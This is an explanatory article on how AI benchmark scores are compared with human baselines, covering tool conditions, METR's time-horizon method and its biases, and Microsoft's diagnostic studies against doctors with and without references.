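# Comparing AI reasoning with the reasoning of people who have tools

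## What is being compared when a model is set against a person with tools?

Results from tests of artificial intelligence often include a score for an AI model and a score for people who took the same test. The comparison depends on who the people were and what tools each side could use. A student scores higher on an arithmetic test with a calculator than without one. A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, scores higher on many tasks when it can run a computer program. A claim that a model multiplies better than people do is incomplete without a description of the tools each side had.

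### Basic terms

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a defined group of people on a test, used as the reference for a model's score. Many tests have none. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that combine images and text and found a human baseline in 49.

A *tool* is anything outside the person or the model that stores, finds or computes something for them, such as paper, a calculator or a search engine. The *tool condition* is the stated list of tools that a person or a model may use in a given test. Someone who works *unaided* has no tools, but readers need to check each time whether the word allows written notes. Multiplying on paper is quite a different task from multiplying in one's head, even though both are done without a calculator.

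The *model* is the trained network alone, which takes in text or images and produces output but cannot open a web page or run a program. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. Model, harness and tools together make up the *system*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human cognitive abilities, recommends testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its inner workings. It concedes that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

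A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes before its answer. For long multiplication, *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks the work into small steps: multiplying one digit by another, adding the carry, picking out the digit to keep, and placing it to the left of the digits already there. The text holds the intermediate results. According to *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), the memory a model needs for multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits if it answers directly, but stays essentially constant if it writes out the steps. A chain of thought does for a model roughly what paper does for a person. A model that writes one and calls no tool still works alone, since the network itself produces the text.

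### The six pairings

The model can work alone or with tools. The person can work unaided, with the ordinary tools of the task, or with those tools and an AI. This makes six possible comparisons, and each is a way to answer a different question.

| | Person unaided | Person with ordinary tools | Person with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone** | Does the network have abilities like those of a human mind? | Can the network do by itself what people need tools for? | Does the person add anything to the model? |
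| **Model with tools** | How far does the technology exceed bare human ability? | Could the system replace the worker? | Does the system still need a person? |

A researcher who wants to know how similar a model's mind is to a person's would compare the model alone with a person who has no tools. Accuracy is weak evidence of that similarity. Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed that a machine might pass for a person in a written conversation. In one of the paper's examples, an interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the imagined respondent pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A machine may have to be slow and sometimes wrong to pass for a person, so a perfect score could count against it.

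The kind of error is more informative. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had five small models answer multiplication problems immediately, without tools or room for intermediate steps. Accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose, much as one would expect of a person. But when one of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern. Two reasoners can therefore have similar scores, and even similar trouble with carries, but calculate differently.

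An employer considering whether a system could replace workers needs a different comparison, between the system and a person with ordinary tools, because accountants work with spreadsheets and programmers with search engines. That comparison includes speed and cost as well as accuracy. A baseline of unaided people would overstate how much work the system could take over.

Assessments of danger depend on what a person can do with an AI. Suppose a model correctly explains a hazardous laboratory procedure that most unaided people could not explain. The explanation adds danger only if a person with the AI gets further than the same person would with a search engine and a library. This difference is the AI's *uplift*. Measuring it requires testing people in both conditions, because it can't be calculated from the model's score alone. Comparing the AI on its own with a person who has an AI then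 helps to show whether the harm still requires a human participant.

### One multiplication in every cell

Multiplying two four-digit numbers, such as 4,827 × 6,394, can illustrate every case in the grid. The school method requires sixteen single-digit multiplications, with carries, and then adding four rows. The answer is 30,863,838.

The closest measurements of people multiplying without tools use smaller numbers. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2016), 47 adults, most of them students in Taiwan, multiplied in their heads with no time limit. They got 91.7% of problems right with two digits by one, 72.7% with four digits by one and 59.6% with two digits by two. By the paper's count, a two-by-two problem takes at least five steps. A four-by-four problem, counted the same way, takes at least seventeen, so an ordinary adult without notes would probably seldom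 get one right. Memory seems to be a large part of the difficulty, since people who were better at holding several numbers in mind and changing them by small sums also multiplied more accurately, with a correlation of 0.615.

People who calculate on paper have less to hold in memory, but they still make errors. Ganor-Stern (2018), in *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?*, gave 25 Israeli college students two-digit multiplication problems to work out on paper without calculators. They got 62% right and took about 18 seconds per problem. That is hardly better than the Taiwanese result for mental arithmetic, though the two groups and their problems differed, so the figures do not show how much paper helps. Ganor-Stern suspects that the wide use of calculators has left adults out of practice. If so, calculators have lowered the scores of people tested without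 them. People who use a calculator avoid most of the difficulty, but they can still make typing errors.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), an MIT Media Lab study of exact arithmetic, tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, on twenty products of four-digit numbers. Without a chain of thought, the model got eight right (40%). In another part of the study, after seeing four examples, the same model called a calculating routine in about 81% of the cases that needed one. If every such call returned the right product, and the model got 40% of the remaining problems right by itself, its accuracy would be 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.40, or about 89%.

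The next table compares these two figures with three for a person. Only the 40% was measured. The 89% is the estimate just made, and the three human figures are illustrative.

| | Person unaided, no notes (10%) | Person with a calculator (98%) | Person with a calculator and an AI (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone (40%)** | Model ahead | Person ahead | Person ahead |
| **Model with a calculator (89%)** | Model ahead | Person ahead | Person ahead |

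In the top row, the model goes from well ahead to far behind when the person picks up a calculator, although the model's weights and the person's skill stay the same. Any figure below 40% for mental arithmetic would give the same reversal. The harness can also change the ranking. If it sent every multiplication to the calculator without waiting for the model to call it, the system would score 100% and beat a person who sometimes mistypes.

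The result also depends on which person is chosen. In the study by Han and colleagues, the best third of participants got 77.8% of two-digit products right and the weakest third got 40.3%. An 1845 note, *Organ of Calculation*, described an eight-year-old in Vermont named Safford who multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers in his head nearly as quickly as others could on paper. If the note is accurate, the small model would lose to Safford even in the unaided comparison.

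Mohsenvand also tested three larger models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which could reason before answering, and describes no tools in the set-up. Each got all 20 of the four-digit products right. That is a small number of problems, but the models also made no errors on the other products in the test, which went up to 20 digits. On this task, they did better than an ordinary adult without tools and as well as one with a calculator. Until recently, models did worse than people with calculators. *How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024) cites a result of 4% for GPT-4 on four-digit multiplication, and *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) lists GPT-4 among the models that fail at it even after training on the task.

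*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested models on multiplying numbers with up to fifteen significant digits. Models that did little or no reasoning before answering performed very poorly, and results improved only when the models could write a long chain of thought. The researchers told the models not to use calculators, but they could not observe what the companies' systems did before answering, and they treat the scores as an upper bound. Describing a commercial product as a "model alone" therefore relies partly on trust that it used no tools.

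### The equipped person before modern AI

Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* describes a person with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, as in effect a universal machine. A universal machine can carry out any procedure that someone can state as exact rules, given enough time and storage. The person uses the paper to store what they would otherwise forget, and the rubber to replace old values with new ones. Discipline means following the rules without skipping steps or improvising. On this account, a person with these tools and a computer can in principle compute the same things, but in practice they differ in speed and error rate. Comparing a computer with a person who has no paper means comparing it with a much more limited machine.

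Mohsenvand built a system close to Turing's description. In Sketchpad, the small Qwen model, trained further on the individual steps of arithmetic, reads three cells of a sheet at a time and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Conventional software writes these down and moves the view. Only 2,446 different views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check the model's output on every one. The system solved all 220 problems in a test of long sums and products, compared with 23 for the original model.

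In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, studied the system that a person forms with tools, concepts and methods. This system included artifacts, language and training as well as the person's basic abilities. He expected that studying how people reach their present level of effectiveness would reveal how to improve it. On this view, even mental multiplication draws on the system, since it relies on written numerals and a method learned at school. The comparison also has to account for training, because a group that has just received a tool is a different baseline from one that has used it for years.

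### Equal tools, the limits of the reasoner, and length

Burnell and colleagues say that people in a baseline study should have the same tools that the researchers expect the AI system to use. But the same tool can help one more than the other. A code interpreter, which runs programs, greatly helps a model that writes code well but does little for a person who has never programmed. Similarly, a model with a chain of thought has its intermediate results in writing. The participants in the Taiwanese study did not, so the Israeli students, who had sheets of paper, are a closer match. There is also no obvious way to compare the students' 18 seconds with the 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) that Kreitner and colleagues saw models use on a single difficult calculation.

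It is also hard to decide what counts as part of the reasoner. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a system that searches the web during a test of historical knowledge shows how well it searches, not what it remembers. A calculator is exact, as Mohsenvand notes, but it moves the computation outside the network. Sketchpad is harder to classify, because the network produces every digit while other software controls where the network looks next. A person doing long multiplication on paper raises a milder form of the same problem, and philosophers disagree about whether such aids can be part of a mind.

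The number of steps in a task can change the result of the comparison even when the tools stay the same. The three commercial models that made no errors on products made some on long sums. With 1,000-digit numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 sums right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 17, and Gemini 4 Argon got 9, mostly because it ran out of its permitted output. Addition is simpler than multiplication, but a sum this long has many more places to make an error. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers looked just like its right ones. A program for exact arithmetic adds thousand-digit numbers as reliably as four-digit ones, so having one can decide the comparison on long sums, even though it would have made no difference to these models on the four-digit product.

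## How is a human baseline with tools built?

The human scores for multiplication in the previous section came from psychology experiments on students, which weren't designed to provide a baseline for AI. People designing such a baseline have to decide who takes the test, which tools the participants get, how long they have, how much they earn and how to score the results. The designers also have to teach participants the interface and enforce any ban on AI assistants.

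Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines from tests of AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. Researchers can also use the checklist to correct a study's design before it begins.

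Of the 49 reports with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated a time limit for the people tested. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question. Only one report gave the screen resolution, even though all the tests involved images.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has documented its baselines in more detail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated rate, usually half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. An error in the human baseline therefore changes the score of every model.

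The original measurements used 170 tasks from three sets. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of single steps, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to hold a password. HCAST contains tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One of them, which takes people about 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data files are converted from one format to another and write a program that does the conversion. RE-Bench consists of research problems in machine learning, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does. People spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts at these tasks, under conditions that differed between the sets.

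| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 66 | 97 | 7 |
| **Human time** | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
| **People** | METR employees | Contractors | Contractors |
| **AI assistants** | Not specified | Banned | Allowed |
| **Goal** | Correct answer | Target score, as fast as possible | Highest score in 8 hours |

### Choosing the people

METR's contractors were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were unfamiliar with the project a task came from.

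This lack of background makes a large difference. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. A maintainer fixed one problem, an error message about a missing file, in 5 minutes. A contractor took 81 minutes, and both solutions got full marks. AI agents, which are models in a harness that lets them act through tools, did worse on these problems than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times.

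The experiment covered only five problems, so the ratio is rough. But Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that rate a factor of 5 to 18 equals about 16 to 29 months of AI progress. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

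### Identical tools and equivalent tools

According to METR, its contractors generally had the same instructions as the AI agents and could take the same actions. On HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment with the same starting files. Text commands were enough to solve every task, and some instructions referred to material on the internet.

Two tool conditions are *identical* if the lists of tools match, and *equivalent* if each side can get the same help from its tools with similar effort. A person with a web browser sees a page's layout, charts and buttons, while a model with a text interface receives the page's words, perhaps mixed with code, and may get nothing from a chart. Listing "web access" for both hides this difference. The person can also be at a disadvantage, because they have to remember and type commands, while a model can produce a whole program at once.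 Giving the person a familiar code editor would make the two lists differ, but it might make the comparison fairer.

Checking that tools are equally useful to people and to the AI is much harder than checking that both have the same list of tools. A partial test would be to give both sides a trivial task that depends on the tool, such as copying a number from a web page. If one side often failed, the interface would be a more likely cause than poor reasoning.

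METR avoided much of the problem by choosing tasks that mostly require no vision. This makes the shared environment fairer but leaves out work at which models are weaker. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived screens poorly.

### Time, pay and practice

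METR paid HCAST contractors for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The bonuses rewarded effort, but they also made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task likely to pay better. Some people also seem to have stopped because they were bored or interrupted. A failure in the data therefore doesn't always mean the task was too hard.

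People who are new to a test also spend time learning how it works. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If someone finishes in ten minutes but spends five of them this way, the baseline is twice as long as the work itself. A practice task would reduce the problem, but people would still have to read each new set of instructions.

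METR's usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. This would have made the timings of the shortest tasks unreliable, because people answered some SWAA questions in less than two seconds. METR therefore built a separate web application that started the timer after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose an answer.

### Keeping AI out of the baseline

METR recorded the screens and audio of HCAST contractors, reviewed the recordings by hand and discarded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. However, a screen recording does not show whether someone is using AI on a phone. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, so a test that allows web search but bans AI needs a rule about reading those summaries.

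The RE-Bench contractors were allowed to use AI, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores. A model succeeds at a RE-Bench task if it reaches the average score of the people who worked on it for seven to nine hours, so any help they got from AI raises the score the model needs. METR's scale therefore mixes two of the comparisons in the previous section's grid, because a system competes with people who have ordinary tools on most tasks but with people who could also use AI on the seven RE-Bench tasks.

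A tool condition that allows AI should name the model. In a pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each used one of two Claude models, and those with the newer model took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. AI can also make it unclear how long a person spent on a task. In a February progress report, METR (2026) notes that many developers now use AI agents to work on several tasks at once.

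### From human times to a time horizon

METR first gives each task a length, which is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. For three times, this is the cube root of their product. If three contractors finish in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, the product is 27,000 and the task's length is 30 minutes. The ordinary average would be almost 32 minutes. A single very slow attempt has less effect on the geometric mean, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better. METR estimates that ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%.

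Each AI agent then attempts each task several times. A computer program scores every attempt, and METR converts the scores into success or failure. The next step is to fit a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half.

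The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It then becomes p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. Suppose an agent gets the following results, which are invented:

| Length of task for people | Agent's success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 4 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 2 |
| 4 hours | 33% | 1/2 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 1/4 |

The odds halve each time the task length doubles, so β is 1. The odds reach 1, an even chance of success, at two hours. This is the agent's 50% time horizon, although no task was exactly that long. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter as long. Real results do not lie exactly on a curve, so METR uses logistic regression to find the values of h and β that fit best. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

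The method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The assumption held fairly well overall, but difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time people spend on instructions may partly explain the small rise in difficulty, because on short tasks it adds minutes that have little to do with how hard the task is.

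### Counting only the successful attempts

In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR leaves out the failures when it calculates how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues explain that estimating people's chance of success at every length of time would have required many more attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to models, such as boredom.

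But a failed attempt is still evidence of how long a task takes. Suppose two more contractors try the 30-minute task from the example above, and each gives up after an hour. Presumably, they would have needed more than 60 minutes. The five times are then 20, 30, 45, more than 60 and more than 60 minutes, so the median is 45 minutes, up from 30 for the three successes alone. If the lengths of all tasks rose by half in this way, the agent's time horizon would go from two hours to three, even though its success rates stayed the same.

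Leaving out people's failed attempts tends to make models look less capable than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including these attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The true correction depends on why people failed. If someone lacked the necessary expertise or gave up to earn more elsewhere, an hour without success is weak evidence of how long a qualified person would need. The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

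Other features of the baseline have the opposite effect. METR believes its task lengths overstate the time that professionals who know the project would need. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out, and both probably vary from task to task.

The meaning of the 50% also depends on how failures are treated, since a model's failures count against it while people's failures are left out of the data. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors by the method they used for models, they got about 1.5 hours. They had expected around eight, because the contractors could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 110 minutes, but this does not establish that it was better than the contractors, because the pay scheme probably made the human figure too low. Still, a person given two hours will not always complete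 a two-hour task.

### How precise the horizons are

METR calculates a range for each time horizon by repeatedly drawing random samples of the task families, tasks and runs, and recalculating the horizon for each sample. For Claude Opus 4.5, the January note gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author, also a main author of the original paper, does not know whether the true figure is closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

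These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four human attempts. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks in the current set, and for 21 of the 169 in the original set, so it relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the ranges by 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If METR's task lengths were all too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

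Choices in the analysis also matter more as models succeed at nearly all the tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. If every task really took twice as long as estimated, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's variations all changed the doubling time by less than 10%. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 went from 195.8 to 196.5 days. But if METR had given harder tasks to stronger contractors, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

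### The latest figures and what they mean

Horizons have grown quickly since the original study. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because there were few very long tasks and their human times were more often guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

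METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Press coverage of the update, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new task set includes much longer tasks, with estimates of how long people would need. No model met the standard on work that called for judgement.

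METR warns against several common misreadings of time horizons. A time horizon of a week does not mean that an AI works for a week, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every week-long task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Separate short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the later problems do not depend on the earlier ones.

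An employer who needs near-certain success can learn little from a 50% horizon. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals, automatic scoring and no colleagues to deal with. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. The direction of the gap is still consistent with METR's own findings. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results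 dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

### The tools on the model's side

Before testing a new model, METR tries it on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The options include Claude Code and Codex, coding harnesses made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent then attempts every task six times, up to a limit on time and text. Adjusting the tools to each model may be necessary to make them equivalent to the people's tools, but it also means that two models' scores can come from different harnesses.

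AI companies report such details unevenly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three leading AI developers with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

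If a developer reports a model's score on a mathematics contest without stating whether the model could run code, readers can't tell whether the model and the students worked under similar conditions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for example, does not allow calculators, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student who has to count the arrangements that satisfy some rule needs an argument that avoids listing them all, while a model with a code interpreter can sometimes write a short program that lists and counts them. The model's score then partly reflects programming, and comparing it with the students' scores compares a model that has a computer with people who have pencil and paper.

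## How much does the result change with the tools people are given?

The value of a tool depends on what the person lacks. A calculator makes long multiplication much easier, but it does little to help a doctor identify a rare infection. A web search or a textbook can supply missing knowledge, a calculator or a program can do exact calculation, and paper or a screen can hold intermediate results. A model will look much better by comparison if a study withholds the tool its participants need, but the result will hardly change if they could do without it.

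Most studies test people under only one tool condition. Readers then have to infer the effect of the tools by comparing studies, which usually also differ in their people, questions and scoring. A few studies have tested the same people, or the same model, in more than one condition.

### People with a web browser

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of difficult science questions. It compares specialists with skilled people from other fields who have open access to the web, so "human performance" on GPQA can mean two quite different baselines. The non-specialists can look up almost any published fact, so if they still do worse than the specialists, it is probably because they lack the training to know what to search for or to understand what they find.

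In BrowseComp, people search the web under a time limit for facts that are hard to find. The answers are publicly available, so the score depends mostly on skill and persistence in searching. The time limit is effectively part of the tool condition, since people can find much more with a browser in a day than in ten minutes. A model can also open and read pages much faster than a person, so it can do more searching within the same time limit.

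In the Virology Capabilities Test, specialists can use the internet while they answer questions about laboratory work in virology. If a model scores higher than they do, a lack of reference material is unlikely to explain the gap, though the specialists may have had too little time or faced questions outside their own narrow field.

None of these designs can show how much the web itself contributed. That would require testing similar people on the same questions without it.

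### Doctors without references

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared AI with doctors who could not look anything up. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each begins with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single diagnosis.

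A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only the findings that the player asks for. If the published case has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible one. In early trials it returned "Not Available", which hinted to players that they were on the wrong track. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

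The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper, but they could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. They had no time limit, although Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. They got 19.9% of the diagnoses right.

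OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% right with only brief instructions. Microsoft's harness, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. The most accurate version runs several panels and combines their conclusions. It got 85.5% right with o3. Nori and colleagues do not describe any web search by the AI.

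Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported a success rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". o3 alone did almost four times as well as the doctors, so most of that gap existed without Microsoft's MAI-DxO panel. Higher spending on tests doesn't explain the gap either. o3 alone ordered $7,850 worth of tests per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors, but a cheaper version of MAI-DxO spent only about $2,400 and still got 79.9% right.

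### The objection that no doctor works this way

According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, AI, or specialists to refer the patient to. A general practitioner with a puzzling case would normally use at least one of these, so the 19.9% describes how generalists perform in a situation that rarely arises. In the title of *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) call the contest itself the wrong question for the future of healthcare.

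Nori and colleagues give three reasons for the ban. The original cases are accessible online, so doctors could have found the answers by searching. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries. Finally, the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability, not the quality of the AI tools they used. They acknowledge that doctors normally have access to these resources and call their human baseline a "first-order approximation".

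Web search could turn up the published answer, which is a good reason to restrict it. That risk is a weaker reason to forbid textbooks, an offline medical reference or advice from a colleague who has not read the case. Any of these would have brought the exercise closer to medical practice while keeping the answer hidden.

The models could have had a similar advantage if the cases were in their training data. Nori and colleagues therefore developed MAI-DxO without the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on these as on the others, so memorised answers probably don't explain its lead. The doctors worked only on these 56 cases.

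Whether the ban was fair depends on the question. If the question is what doctors and models can do from memory, the ban makes the two sides more alike because neither could look anything up, although a model has processed far more medical text during training than a doctor could read in a lifetime. But a hospital deciding whether to use the system needs to know how it compares with doctors who have their usual resources.

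Reference books would not have solved every problem with the baseline. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists, and they argue that no single doctor could be expected to master such a wide range of cases. In a suspected cancer case, for example, a primary care doctor would form initial hypotheses and refer the patient to a cancer specialist, who would oversee the advanced tests. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with a hospital's whole team.

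The cases are also unusually hard. All the patients are ill, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in healthy people.

### The later test with references

*Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 83% on the complex cases and 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases. This time the human baseline on the complex cases came from generalists who could consult reference materials. They got 36% right, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

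| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors' references** | Banned | Allowed |
| **Doctors' score** | 19.9% | 36% |
| **MAI-DxO's best score** | 85.5% | 83% |
| **Difference** | 65.6 points | 47 points |
| **Ratio** | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, accordingly described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The ratio of the system's accuracy to the doctors' fell by almost half, but the difference in percentage points fell by only a little over a quarter. Ratios are very sensitive to a low human score; if the doctors had got half the cases right, no system could have been more than twice as accurate.

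References may have produced much of the 16-point rise in the doctors' score, but the two results don't establish this, because a change in the doctors, the cases or the time they spent could also have contributed. Individual doctors vary a great deal. The best one in the 2025 study got 41% right without references, which is more than the doctors with references averaged in 2026.

The newer study still leaves out the specialists who would usually handle such patients. The system's lead over doctors was smaller on the emergency cases, which are more typical of everyday medicine. 凤凰网 reports that it was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on those cases, so the doctors must have got about 47% right. Much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital, which is needed because researchers can't tell from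 a simulation whether patients would do better.

### The same clinicians before and after a search

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* provides more direct evidence, because the same clinicians worked on the same cases with and without tools. The paper introduced AMIE, a language model for diagnostic reasoning, and tested it on 302 difficult cases from published reports. Two of the study's 20 clinicians read each case, and each first listed possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list with search engines and standard medical resources, while the other had those tools and AMIE. A list counted as correct if its first ten entries included the right diagnosis.

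Unaided clinicians included the right diagnosis in 33.6% of cases, clinicians with search in 44.4%, and AMIE alone in 59.1%. The paper also gives 36.1% for clinicians without AMIE's assistance, so search added about 8 or 11 percentage points, depending on the starting figure. That is roughly two fifths of the gap between unaided clinicians and AMIE.

Search may not account for all of this gain. The clinicians used it when they looked at a case a second time, and the second look might have helped even without new information. The cases also came from published reports, so a search could have turned up the report for the case, which is what Nori and colleagues wanted to prevent. Both effects would make search seem more useful than it is with a new patient. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without tools would have separated the benefit of search from that of extra thought.

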